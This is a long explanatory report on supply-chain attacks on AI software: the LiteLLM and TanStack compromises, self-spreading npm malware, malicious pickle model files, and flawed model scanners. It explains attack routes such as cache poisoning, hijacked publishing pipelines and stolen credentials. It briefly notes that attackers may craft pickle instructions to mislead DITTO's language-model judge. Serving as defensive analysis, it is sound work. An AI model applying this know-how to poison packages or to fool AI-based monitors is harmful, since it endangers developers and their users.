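| GitHub token of a third engineer | Through a build pipeline on GitHub | Deleted records of the release |

The Agent Platform needed permission only to propose changes, but its token carried the owner's full rights over every LiteLLM repository. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) adds that the token belonged to a person's account rather than a service account. A more limited token would have stopped the attack at the second row of the table, even with the master key still valid.

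The attacker then changed the pipeline to take its source code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real one, BerriAI/litellm. The pipeline compiled the altered code, signed the result and published it as usual. As at SolarWinds, the signature was genuine and the official source code for that version was clean. But the container image's build record named the hyphenated repository, so a user who compared the names carefully could have spotted the substitution.

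The new malware also used startup files. On machines that ran LiteLLM as a gateway, it tried to copy the database table with the provider keys. It also looked for the login files of AI programming tools such as Codex and Cursor. About four and a half hours after the first thefts, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon keys could access. The security company Wiz linked this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models at someone else's expense. GitGuardian found no evidence that TeamPCP was responsible this time.

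Wiz reports about 49,000 PyPI downloads of the bad version. Socket puts LiteLLM's usual traffic at 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 230,000 in the 101 minutes before the quarantine. By the same method as for March, about 21% of installs took the bad version, less than half the earlier share. More users may have learned to pin their versions, though the two sets of figures come from different sources and neither counts container images.

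### Would the usual defenses have worked?

A lockfile would have protected the shop in both months, provided its developers did not update it while a bad version was available. In March, LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its build instructions fixed the version of every package. In October, the image itself was malicious. Users who requested it by a movable tag, such as "latest" or "main-stable", received the malware, while those who had fixed the image's hash did not.

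Some developers mistake the output of pip freeze for a lockfile. It lists packages and their versions but no hashes, so PyPI does not count it as one. Hashes also do not protect a developer who creates the lockfile while a malicious release is available. StepSecurity found that the malicious startup file in LiteLLM 1.82.8 appeared in the package's own list of contents with a correct hash.

In March, LiteLLM could have used the same defense against Trivy by pinning the scanner to a specific version. For pipelines that ran Trivy through its GitHub Action, pinning to a version tag was not enough, because the attackers had pointed the tags at different code. PyPI recommends pinning Actions to a commit hash, which cannot be redirected this way. Pinning would not have helped LiteLLM in October, because the attacker came in through its accounts rather than a dependency.

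Short-lived publishing tokens would probably have made the March attack harder. The attackers altered the Trivy scanner on March 19 and published the bad versions of LiteLLM on March 24, so they may have held the PyPI token for days. A token that lasted only minutes would have expired by then. But malware running inside the publishing step could request a new token and use it immediately, so the scanner would also have needed to run outside that step.

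By October LiteLLM used short-lived PyPI tokens, but the attacker did not need to steal one because the pipeline obtained a valid token itself when it published the release. The switch to short-lived tokens meant that LiteLLM published to PyPI through its GitHub accounts, and the stolen tokens for those accounts did not expire quickly.

Two-person approval inside LiteLLM's pipeline would not have stopped the March attack, because the attackers bypassed the pipeline. In October the attacker got past two-person approval by using one engineer's account to start the release and another's to approve it. The owner's token let the attacker steal the other accounts, so the chance of losing two was much closer to the chance of losing one than it would have been if the thefts were independent. For example, if each account had a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of losing two particular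 accounts to independent thefts would be 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or one in 2,500.

The rule that LiteLLM had relaxed might have worked better, because it depended on a laptop that the attacker did not have. This is uncertain, since someone with an owner's rights can change many of the settings that protect a release. LiteLLM has since stopped storing a key for signing its container images, which removes one thing to steal but does not stop an attacker who controls the pipeline.

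### Waiting a few days

Waiting a few days before installing any new release would have kept the three bad versions of LiteLLM off users' machines in both months, because PyPI removed each of them within about two and a half hours. Developers can set such a waiting period in pip and in uv, another installer for Python packages. PyPI gives three days as an example.

If everyone waited to install new versions, security companies could still discover malware, because they examine new packages as they appear. Their reports triggered an automatic quarantine of the malicious Telnyx versions, although that took 3 hours and 42 minutes, longer than for LiteLLM. But reports from users might be lost. McMahon found the March attack because he had installed the new version, and PyPI received 13 reports from users. Waiting is also of little use against a patient attacker like the one behind the XZ Utils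 backdoor, which stayed hidden for five weeks.

Waiting, like a lockfile, also delays urgent repairs. After the bad releases in March, LiteLLM told users to stay on 1.82.6 or an earlier version until it had a new one that it considered safe. Later that spring it announced a vulnerability in the gateway's API key check that affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including 1.82.6, which had been safe from the malware. Microsoft described intruders who had probably got into a LiteLLM gateway through flaws in the software and then collected credentials from it.

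PyPI's answer is to delay ordinary releases but use a vulnerability scanner to let security fixes through at once. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that update dependencies automatically, already exempt security updates from the waiting period by default. A developer can also override the wait by hand for a single package. This seems a good compromise, but it relies on somebody having identified the release as a security update. A fix that the maintainers include in a routine release without mentioning it will be delayed like any other update.

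Even an immediate update may come too late if attackers can work out the flaw from its fix. LiteLLM argues that AI agents have made this much easier, and has announced a private registry where it will release fixes for the most serious flaws before publishing them. Organizations with access will have time to update before outsiders can study the change. LiteLLM promises that every fix will still become public, but until then, users without access will be running software with a serious flaw that a growing number of people know about. With PHP2Shell, a similar secret leaked hours before the planned release.

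### Microsoft's agent framework

On November 17, less than a month after the second LiteLLM attack, somebody published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's official Python package for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) puts the package's usual downloads at about 193,000 a month, a tiny fraction of LiteLLM's. The malware again ran from a startup file. The framework still worked normally because both versions used Microsoft's genuine core package.

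PyPI quarantined the first version, 1.26.1, but the attacker still uploaded 1.26.2. Removing a bad file is not enough while its publisher's credentials still work. Deleting LiteLLM's configuration file in May had not been enough either.

Besides copying stored credentials, the malware requested new ones from Microsoft's cloud service, using the identity of the machine it was running on. The second version also tried this with GitHub. StepSecurity could not confirm that any of these requests succeeded. If any did, replacing every stored password would not have shut the attacker out, because the new tokens remain valid until they expire and a machine that is still infected can request more. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends running builds in environments that are deleted after each job, with credentials that last less than an hour and outgoing connections only to approved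 addresses.

Three security companies caught the malicious versions, but none could explain how the attacker had gained the right to publish under Microsoft's name.

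## TanStack and Mistral AI, 2026: malicious packages with valid build certificates

On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of free JavaScript libraries for building websites. The malware stole credentials and used them to infect other packages, and within hours it reached Mistral AI, a French company that develops language models. The malicious TanStack versions had valid provenance attestations (signed build records).

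### What an attestation records

npm's attestations use the format of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard for secure builds. These are its main fields:

| Field | What it records | In the malicious TanStack versions |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Name and hash of the finished file | The malicious package |
| Build type | The kind of process that made the file | A pipeline on GitHub |
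| External parameters | Inputs from outside the build service, such as the repository and branch | TanStack's real repository and main branch |
| Resolved dependencies | Files the build fetched, including the exact version of the source | TanStack's genuine source code |
| Builder | The service that ran the build | A machine hosted by GitHub |
| Metadata | An identifier for the run, with start and finish times | A run that ended in failure |

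Everything in the last column was accurate, because the attacker had got inside the real pipeline. The format has no field for whether the source code is harmless, whether the person who changed it had permission, or whether the run succeeded. The list of fetched files may also be incomplete. A build can take files from a cache that earlier runs have filled, which is how the TanStack malware came in, and the attestation does not list this directly.

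SLSA's *Build* defines four levels for build pipelines. L0 has no requirements. At L1, a project provides an attestation, which helps catch mistakes such as building from the wrong version but is trivial to forge. L2 requires a hosted build service that creates and signs the attestation, so users can detect tampering after the build. L3 adds protection during the build by requiring the service to stop one run from influencing another and to keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps the project defines.

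### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics is a widely used Python library for recognizing objects in images. Between December 4 and 7, 2024, an attacker published four malicious versions of it. These versions installed a program that uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency, as Schulz, Tracey and colleagues describe in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (2024). The first version stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

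PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes how attestations helped the investigators. The first two malicious versions had valid attestations from the library's usual pipeline, which ruled out an upload with a stolen PyPI token. The malicious code therefore had to be in the source or have entered during the build. The investigators found that the attacker had tampered with the pipeline's cache. The other two versions had no attestations and matched no activity in the source repository. The attacker had uploaded them with an old PyPI token that the pipeline could still read, possibly left over from before the project adopted short-lived tokens.

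Ultralytics' chief executive said the attack appeared to have bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. Socket, a security company, reports that William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, which had helped build the signing system, replied that the attestations were valid and the fault lay in Ultralytics' own pipeline. PyPI agreed, and advised all projects to avoid using shared caches when building releases and a GitHub setting called pull_request_target, both of which TanStack was using seventeen months later.

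### TanStack: a trap in the cache

Anyone can propose a change to a public project on GitHub by copying the repository, editing the copy and opening a pull request. A pipeline that tests the proposal normally waits for a maintainer's approval if the contributor is new. If the pipeline uses the pull_request_target trigger, it starts without approval and runs as part of the project. This is fine if the pipeline only adds a label or a comment, but dangerous if it also runs the newcomer's code. TanStack had such a pipeline to measure how a proposed change would affect the size of its packages.

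TanStack's *Postmortem* gives the sequence on May 11, in Universal Time:

1. At 10:49 the attacker opened a pull request that claimed to simplify the build. At 11:11 the attacker added malicious code to it, and the size check ran that code.
2. The code put malware into a cache of downloaded packages, under the name that the release pipeline would look for. By 11:31 the attacker had removed the malicious change and closed the pull request.
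3. At 19:15 a maintainer accepted an unrelated repair from someone else. This started the release pipeline, which loaded the cache and ran the malware.
4. The malware read the pipeline's identity token from the machine's memory and, at 19:20, used it to upload packages directly to npm.

A second accepted change started the pipeline again, and at 19:26 npm received another malicious version of each package.

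The developer who wrote the size check saw part of the danger and tried to give the job read-only permissions. But GitHub's cache uses a separate token that those permissions do not cover, and the size check shared a cache with the release pipeline. npm accepted the uploads because the identity token belonged to the right pipeline, and any code running in that pipeline could use it. Nobody stole a permanent npm password or token.

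The malware broke TanStack's tests, so the pipeline skipped its normal publishing step and both runs failed. An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50. TanStack had no alert of its own, and it acknowledged in its postmortem that an attacker who had not broken the tests could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. The maintainers could not withdraw most of the bad versions, because npm does not let a project remove a package that others depend on. They had to mark those versions as deprecated and wait for npm's staff.

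StepSecurity, a company that monitors build pipelines, reported that the packages carried valid attestations at L3, the highest level. SLSA (2026) corrected the level, explaining that the attestations were valid but that npm's built-in system reaches only L2. An L3 service would have blocked the attack by preventing the size check from planting files for the release pipeline. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but the standard explicitly forbids sharing caches in this way. SLSA also recommends an alert whenever a failed run publishes a package, which would have exposed the attack within minutes.

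TanStack has since removed the dangerous setting, switched off its caches and pinned the add-ons in its pipelines to exact versions. Masiero, in *After cyberattacks*, reports that TanStack also considered accepting pull requests by invitation only, but worried about discouraging newcomers who might later become maintainers. AsyncAPI, a project for describing how programs exchange messages, still had the same setting in July, and an attacker used it to get in. According to Microsoft (2026), the attacker stole a token, changed the source code and let the official pipelines publish the result, again with valid attestations.

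### How a package spreads itself

npm can run a script automatically while it installs a package. The TanStack malware used this to search the computer for credentials. If it found the right to publish packages, it looked up what else the victim maintained, added itself to those packages and published new versions. Anyone who installed one of them could become the next source. Security companies call this family of malware Shai-Hulud, after the giant sandworms in *Dune*, and the version from spring 2026 Mini Shai-Hulud.

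An invented example shows why the speed of removal matters. Suppose that developers install an infected package 1,000 times an hour, that one install in 500 happens on a machine with publishing rights, and that each of those machines can publish five packages. If the bad version stays up for an hour, it leads to

1,000 × 1/500 × 5 = 10

newly infected packages. If each of those does the same, the next round adds 100 and the one after that 1,000. If npm removes every bad version after three minutes instead, each infected package leads to only half a new one on average, and the outbreak dies out after about two packages (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2). Real outbreaks are less regular, since most packages have few users and a handful have millions.

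Build servers speed up the spread because they install packages many times a day without anyone watching and often hold publishing tokens. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that by May 12, security companies had counted at least 169 infected packages and 373 malicious versions, although the counts differed and were still rising.

### Mistral AI and OpenAI

Malicious versions of Mistral AI's JavaScript packages appeared on npm at 22:45, less than three and a half hours after the first TanStack uploads. There were nine, three for each of three packages that connect programs to Mistral's models. None worked as malware, because the script meant to start the malicious code referred to a file that did not exist. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traces the attack to a developer's infected device.

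The malicious code in version 2.4.6 of the Python package did work, but only on Linux. When a program loaded the package, the code downloaded a second file, which had the same name as the transformers library, and ran it in the background to collect credentials. The package was available for a few hours after midnight. If the online shop's chatbot used a Mistral model, a routine update that night could have given the attackers the shop's cloud keys.

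This upload bypassed Mistral's usual pipeline. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), a vulnerability database entry, notes that the source repository contained no matching version, change or pipeline run. Whoever uploaded the package must have had another way to publish, perhaps a forgotten token like the one at Ultralytics. A tool that accepted only files with an attestation from Mistral's pipeline would have rejected the package.

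Mistral AI closed its investigation on May 14 and reported no impact on its infrastructure. TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM, claimed to have Mistral's source code and offered it for $25,000. TechNadu said in *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* that it could not verify the claim. Mistral's statement about its infrastructure does not fully rule out the claim, since a developer's own device may also hold source code.

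The attackers also published a malicious version of a Python package from Guardrails AI, but OpenAI appears to be the only other AI company that reported infected machines. OpenAI says in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the malware infected two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from source repositories those employees could access. The company found no evidence that anyone had reached user data or altered its software, and it replaced every credential in those repositories.

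The repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. A thief could have used them to make a fake ChatGPT app look genuine, so OpenAI replaced them as well. Mac users had to update their apps by June 12. OpenAI left the old Mac certificate valid until then because revoking it immediately might have stopped users from downloading the existing apps or opening them for the first time. In the meantime, OpenAI arranged for Apple not to approve new apps signed with the old certificate.

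OpenAI had already begun introducing a waiting period for new packages, after a March attack on axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests. The setting would have prevented the download, but the two infected devices had not yet received it. GitHub has since made a three-day wait the default for ordinary updates through Dependabot.

### Lightning, keyv and Tensorlake

The TanStack attack was one of several such attacks in 2026. In April, attackers compromised the PyPI package of Lightning, a library for training models. According to NewMaxx, TeamPCP carried out both of these attacks, as well as earlier ones on Bitwarden's command-line tool and packages for SAP software.

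In August an attacker took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a JavaScript caching library, and added malware directly to its source code. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, an opinion column, reports that the attack infected more than 1,280 packages within hours. Researchers named this campaign ChainDrop.

Tensorlake, whose service runs AI agents in isolated environments, was compromised next. On October 7, somebody added malicious code to its repository under a maintainer's name, and a day later the project's own pipeline published it on npm, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026). The isolated environments did not protect developers, because the malware ran on their own computers during installation. Researchers detected it after about 11 minutes. At roughly 12,000 downloads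 a week, the package would have been downloaded about 13 times in that period, far fewer than a package like keyv.

The Tensorlake malware also left settings files in any source repositories it could reach, so that it would run again when someone opened the project in Claude Code or Microsoft's VS Code editor. Another part of the malware kept checking whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If the victim revoked the token, the malware could run code to delete the victim's personal files. Victims therefore had to remove the checking program before revoking the token, although experts usually advise revoking stolen credentials at once.

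It is uncertain whether the same people were behind these attacks. The Hacker News treats Tensorlake as part of ChainDrop, while *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, mentions only that Socket found similarities. Shared code is weak evidence in any case, since attackers can copy it. The program that read the token from memory at TanStack was copied word for word from a March 2025 attack, including the comment that credited its author.

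### Were the attestations any use?

The SC Media column argues that the attestation in the keyv attack was accurate even though the build was malicious, and that the industry had treated a check on where a package comes from as a check on whether it is safe. The criticism is fair, because a developer who compared the repository, pipeline and builder with the expected ones would have found nothing wrong with the malicious versions of either TanStack or keyv.

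Supporters of attestations value them more as evidence. Martin-Jones, writing for Google's open-source security team in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, says that attestations let investigators audit the Ultralytics attack while it was under way. They are also hard to dispute afterwards. In September 2026 an attacker rewrote the release pipeline of a small package for AI tools and published malware through it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that the attestation was still in a public log after the package was withdrawn, and that it identified the attacker's change to the source.

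A missing attestation can itself be a warning. StepSecurity calls it the telltale signal in the axios attack. The warning is useful only for the few projects that normally provide attestations.

Until October 2026, npm identified the repository allowed to publish a package only by name. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could register the old name and publish new versions of the package with valid attestations. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) says it is unknown whether anyone did this. GitHub, which owns npm, now ties the permission to the repository's permanent identity after the first successful release.

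An independent rebuild would have exposed the malware at TanStack, because another party's machines would not have used the poisoned cache. At keyv, the source code was malicious, so a rebuild would have reproduced the malware. For such cases, SLSA has added a Source Track, which records how each change entered the source code and whether it met the project's review requirements. Users could then reject a release containing a change that only one person had seen. That would make a single stolen account less useful, but the LiteLLM attacker got past a two-person rule in October by stealing two engineers' accounts.

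## Model files that run code when they are opened

Many model files use pickle, a Python format that can make a computer run a program as soon as somebody opens the file. These files seem safer than the software packages that LiteLLM and TanStack distribute, because everybody expects packages to contain code, while model weights are only numbers.

### Pickle and safetensors

A running model exists in memory as Python objects, mostly large arrays of numbers. To share the model, its maker saves these objects to a file. The user's computer must then turn the file back into objects, a step called deserialization.

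A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and Python carries them out in order. To rebuild one array of weights, a typical file has Python do the following:

1. Import a function by name, in this case one that builds arrays.
2. Collect the function's inputs, such as the array's dimensions and the location of its numbers.
3. Call the function with these inputs.
4. Add the finished array to the model.

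The first instruction can name any function on the computer, including one that passes commands to the operating system. If an attacker's file names that function and supplies a command as its input, Python runs the command. The file can then continue with the normal instructions, so the user gets a working model and notices nothing. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a pickle file can also alter objects that already exist in the running program.

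Suppose a developer at the online shop downloads a small model to pick out angry customer messages. If the file contains malicious code, that code runs when her program loads the model, before the model reads any messages. The attacker can then copy the same passwords and cloud keys that the LiteLLM malware looked for.

Safetensors, a newer format from Hugging Face, has no instructions, so a file cannot specify a function for Python to call. The file starts with a list of the arrays that gives each one's name, number format, dimensions and position. The rest is the arrays' numbers. The program that opens the file must already have the code to build the model. An attacker could still exploit a bug in that program or hide a backdoor in the weights.

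### Code from the model's repository

Safetensors does not protect a developer who lets the model's repository supply its own code. The transformers library includes code for common types of model. The makers of a new type can put its code in their repository, next to the weights, and transformers will download and run it if the developer turns on the trust_remote_code option. This code is at least ordinary text, so she can read it first. She also has to keep requesting the exact revision she read, because otherwise the owner, or a stranger who has taken over the owner's name, could replace the code.

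Some libraries have run code from a model's settings without such an option. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found three such libraries, including Nvidia's NeMo and Salesforce's Uni2TS. All three libraries used a tool called Hydra to turn the settings into Python objects, in a way that let the settings run any code. A scanner that examined only the weights would have missed code hidden in the settings.

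### Where 16,977 flagged models went

Security companies scan the models on Hugging Face and publish warnings about unsafe ones. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, an October 2026 study by Nguyen, Le and Babar of Adelaide University, examined whether developers use the flagged models anyway. The researchers started with a public database run by the company Protect AI, which listed 16,977 models as unsafe in January 2026. Most of the flagged models whose use they studied in detail had a deserialization problem, and others could run code while answering a request.

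The researchers searched GitHub for the exact name of each model. On Hugging Face, they looked for models fine-tuned from the flagged ones and for Spaces, which are small web applications that Hugging Face hosts.

| Place | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
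| Fine-tuned descendants | 136 (0.8%) | 419 descendants with 22,963 downloads |
| Hosted applications | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

They then examined 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test files, to see how programs use the models. For each file, software drew a graph of how the model's name passes from one step of the program to the next, and an algorithm searched the graphs for the most common patterns.

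The researchers found 195 distinct patterns in how programs load models. In the most common ones, the program passes the model's name directly to a function that downloads or loads the model, or stores the name in a variable first. In others, the program loads the model only under some condition. The conditions the researchers found were practical, such as whether the computer already had a copy, rather than safety checks. No pattern included a check of the model's hash or origin.

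This finding is weaker than it sounds, because a search for common patterns misses precautions that only a few developers take. The search could also hardly have recognized the most common safeguard, which is pinning a model to one revision. Developers normally do this by writing the revision's hash as fixed text, and the researchers removed most fixed text from the graphs to simplify them.

### One model followed downstream

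Apart from models made for testing, the one with the most mentions was lxyuan/distilbert-student, the study's short name for a model that labels text as positive, neutral or negative. The shop's developer might well choose it for her angry customers. According to its model card, Hugging Face's *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student*, it covers twelve languages. Its maker trained it in about half an hour in May 2023 to imitate a larger model, with which it agreed 88% of the time, and saved the weights in PyTorch's older format, which uses pickle. (PyTorch is the most common library for building and training models.)

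People have downloaded the model more than 655,000 times. It appears in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 hosted applications, and has 24 fine-tuned descendants. Those 24 descendants have been downloaded 11,925 times, more than half the total for all 419 descendants in the study.

Five of the repositories publish container images, including Activepieces, a tool for automating office work. The study treats this as evidence that the model has reached production systems. However, the Activepieces file that names the model is written in TypeScript, while pickle is a Python format. The program therefore probably sends text to Hugging Face's servers instead of opening the weights itself.

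Only four of the 24 descendants had moved to safetensors. Several others triggered warnings about pickle, and the study suggests that the vulnerability may have spread to them. They may have inherited the format, but they would not normally inherit malicious instructions. A developer who fine-tunes a model opens the parent's file, trains the model in memory and saves a new file. Any malicious instructions in the parent's file would run on the developer's computer, but the new file would contain only the instructions needed to rebuild the new model. A backdoor in the weights can pass to descendants because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights.

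### What a flag proves

Protect AI flags suspicious models as well as malicious ones. Its *PAIT-PKL-101* applies the PKL-101 flag to a pickle file with a suspicious operation that nobody has conclusively found to be malicious, while PKL-100 covers malicious code. The sentiment model has a third kind of flag, PYTCH-100, which warns that a PyTorch model runs code when it loads. The study describes the model as confirmed malicious but does not explain what the code does, and the model card records an ordinary training run.

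The same flag appears in Palo Alto Networks' *jameslahm / yoloe*, the database entry for a model from the YOLO family, which recognizes objects in images. Scanners often flag YOLO models. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 files that Hugging Face's own scanner had labeled unsafe and found them all harmless. Most were YOLO models that used a general-purpose Python function to rebuild some of their parts. A different scanner produced the 16,977 flags, so this result does not show that those models are safe, but it does make a flag on its own rather weak evidence of an attack.

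The other large numbers also look smaller on closer inspection. The most-mentioned model, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The analysis of Python code outside tests covered only 817 of the 5,040 repositories, or 16%. Within the most common libraries, the researchers found 553 places where a program loaded a flagged model in the way its flag warned about. In 261 of these, the developer had left out or switched off an available safeguard. In another 272, the loading function had no safeguard, according to the study.

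Even the figure of 553 is uncertain. The study counts a PyTorch loading command as unsafe unless the developer asked for restricted loading, which blocks unknown functions. But PyTorch has used restricted loading by default since version 2.6, so the same command can be dangerous in an older version and fairly safe in a newer one.

Protect AI also rarely flagged both a parent model and its descendants. It had flagged only 43 of the 419 descendants, about 10%. Of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged. Missing scans may explain part of this, since most descendants of the sentiment model had never been scanned.

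The search could not see private code, or model names that a program assembles while running. The study does show convincingly that the warnings appear only on a web page, so a developer whose program downloads a flagged model by name gets no message. The researchers propose showing the warning at the moment of download. Many libraries use the same few Hugging Face functions to fetch models, so changing those functions would reach most users.

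### ShadowMQ: a flaw that spread by copying

Programs also use pickle to exchange data while they run, because it is convenient. A large model often needs several computers, and the serving software on each must send messages to the others. Many projects use a library called ZeroMQ for this. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and immediately unpickles it. If outsiders can reach the connection and the server does not check who is sending, they can make the server run their code without the victim downloading anything.

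Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how the company found this flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then in one serving program after another. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives two severity scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. By the time Oligo published its findings in November 2025, the projects had responded as follows:

| Project | Response |
|---|---|
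| Llama Stack (Meta) | Replaced pickle with JSON, a text format for data, in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default in May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM (Nvidia) | Added a check, in May 2025, that messages carry a code made with a secret key |
| Max Server (Modular) | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format, in June 2025 |
| SGLang | Made incomplete repairs |
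| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | Had not repaired the flaw in this research project |

Some of these projects had copied the flaw. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo reports nearly identical code in the other projects, which could mean that they copied it too or that several teams independently chose the same convenient function.

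Suppose the shop had been running its model on SGLang when vLLM's flaw entered the public databases in May 2025. Its scanner would have found no vLLM among the shop's components and given no warning, although the shop was running the same faulty code. A bill of materials would not have helped, because it does not record where each file inside a component came from.

Copied code also does not receive later repairs automatically. The Log4j repair reached most products slowly, but it could spread through their recorded dependencies. A repair to vLLM does not reach SGLang until SGLang's developers notice it and make the same change. Searching for the faulty code, as Oligo did to find the other projects, works better than searching for component names.

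Oligo, which sells a product that detects such attacks, also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to AI servers. The total includes connections from programs that use ZeroMQ without pickle, so the number of vulnerable servers must be lower.

### Scanners

Hugging Face scans pickle files with a free program called PickleScan and shows the result next to each file. PickleScan finds the functions a file would import and compares them with lists of safe and dangerous ones. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) points out that such lists are never complete.

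Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on nine files built to evade them. PickleScan flagged two, while ModelScan and Fickling flagged none. Seven of the files came from earlier research, and no scanner could analyze any of them. Results on these evasive files do not show how often the scanners miss ordinary malware. A hub could also stop files like those seven by blocking everything its scanner cannot read. But PickleScan has had flaws of its own, and KBI Media's *PyTorch Users at Risk* reprints a report on three previously unknown ones.

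A scanner can also look accurate because it gives up on the hard cases. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, tested scanners on 70 malicious and 65 harmless types of file:

| Scanner | Malicious types detected | Harmless types flagged | Types without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 22 of 70 | 0 of 65 | 68 |
| Fickling | 60 of 70 | 50 of 65 | 25 |
| ModelAudit | 70 of 70 | 60 of 65 | 0 |

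ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, but it gave one for only 49.6% of the types. ModelAudit flagged nearly every file, including all the malicious ones. False alarms are probably less common in practice, because the researchers made all the files themselves and many of the harmless ones used unusual instructions that a cautious scanner should flag.

They are still common enough to matter. On real, harmless models, Qin and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 25.4% for PickleScan. Suppose that a company scans 10,000 files, of which 10 are malicious, and that PickleScan catches all 10. It also flags

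0.254 × 9,990 ≈ 2,537

harmless files. Only one alarm in about 255 is real, and a developer who has checked a few dozen by hand without finding anything will probably stop checking.

Qin and colleagues built the DITTO scanner to reduce false alarms by checking what a file does with each function. It follows the pickle instructions without carrying out the risky ones, and records the inputs each function receives. A language model then judges whether these function calls are a normal way to rebuild a model. In tests, DITTO detected all 92 malicious files and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. In the example above, that rate would produce about 70 false alarms, so one alarm in eight would be real.

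The test somewhat favored DITTO because many of the files came from the collection its designers had used to study other scanners' weaknesses. An attacker who knows a language model will read the instructions may also try to write some that mislead it.

### Restricted loading

PyTorch's restricted loading option, weights_only, still reads the pickle instructions in a file but imports only functions on a short list of safe ones. Opening a malicious file then causes an error instead of running a command.

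For years, PyTorch's documentation recommended the `weights_only=True` option as the safe way to load a model from an untrusted source. In April 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) disclosed that a malicious file could run commands even with the option on, in every version up to 2.5.1. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Ji'an Zhou, who found it, noted in the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* that people used the option because they knew ordinary loading was unsafe. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

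Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) dates the publication of a second flaw to January 27, 2026. A malicious file could corrupt memory during restricted loading, and possibly run code that way. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0, but Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable. One of those packages is version 2.6.0, which includes the fix for the first flaw but not the second.

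Restricted loading also rejects some harmless models. PickleBall, a research tool that works in a similar way, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of 51 YOLO models. A developer who needs one of these will be tempted to switch the protection off, which only requires setting weights_only to false. The Adelaide researchers found a program that did this to load a flagged model it had downloaded.

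### What developers do about it

In an earlier study, *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), the same researchers, Nguyen, Le and Babar, collected what developers say about security. They used a small language model to find 312,868 posts about security problems on Hugging Face and GitHub, and then read a sample of 753 closely. The total is somewhat too high, because about 13% of the posts they checked were not about security.

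Unsafe deserialization came up 85 times among roughly 1,500 problems in the sample. The most common complaint was about incompatible components, which the study counts as a security problem because incompatibility can crash a system. Only 320 of all the posts mentioned an official vulnerability number, so a company that watches only the official databases will miss most of what developers report.

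Some developers proposed that transformers should open pickle files only if the user had explicitly allowed it. Others recommended safetensors, or added warnings to the documentation of loading functions. A few suggested running risky code in an isolated environment, which would limit the damage whatever the format. But Nguyen and colleagues found that few projects adopted such measures, because they were too complicated. Users also complained about scanners that flagged harmless models.

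Changing the format is less work for developers than any of this, and it is largely happening. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Only 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files, but some of those held very popular models, including one from OpenAI with 7.2 million downloads a month. The figure also excludes older models, such as the 2023 sentiment model, which stay in use as long as someone runs code that loads them.

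A repository can also use both formats. One on Hugging Face stores the model's weights in a 1.11-gigabyte safetensors file but the list of labels that the model assigns in a 681-byte pickle file. A program that needs the labels has to open the pickle file, and even a file that small can hold a malicious command.

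## Names that change owner: torchtriton in 2022 and Hugging Face models in 2025

Software usually requests a component by name, and a registry or hub determines which files it receives. The files, or the person who controls them, can change while the name stays the same. The LiteLLM and TanStack attackers had to get into the real owner's accounts or build pipeline, but if the name a product requests is unclaimed, an attacker only has to register it.

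### torchtriton, December 2022

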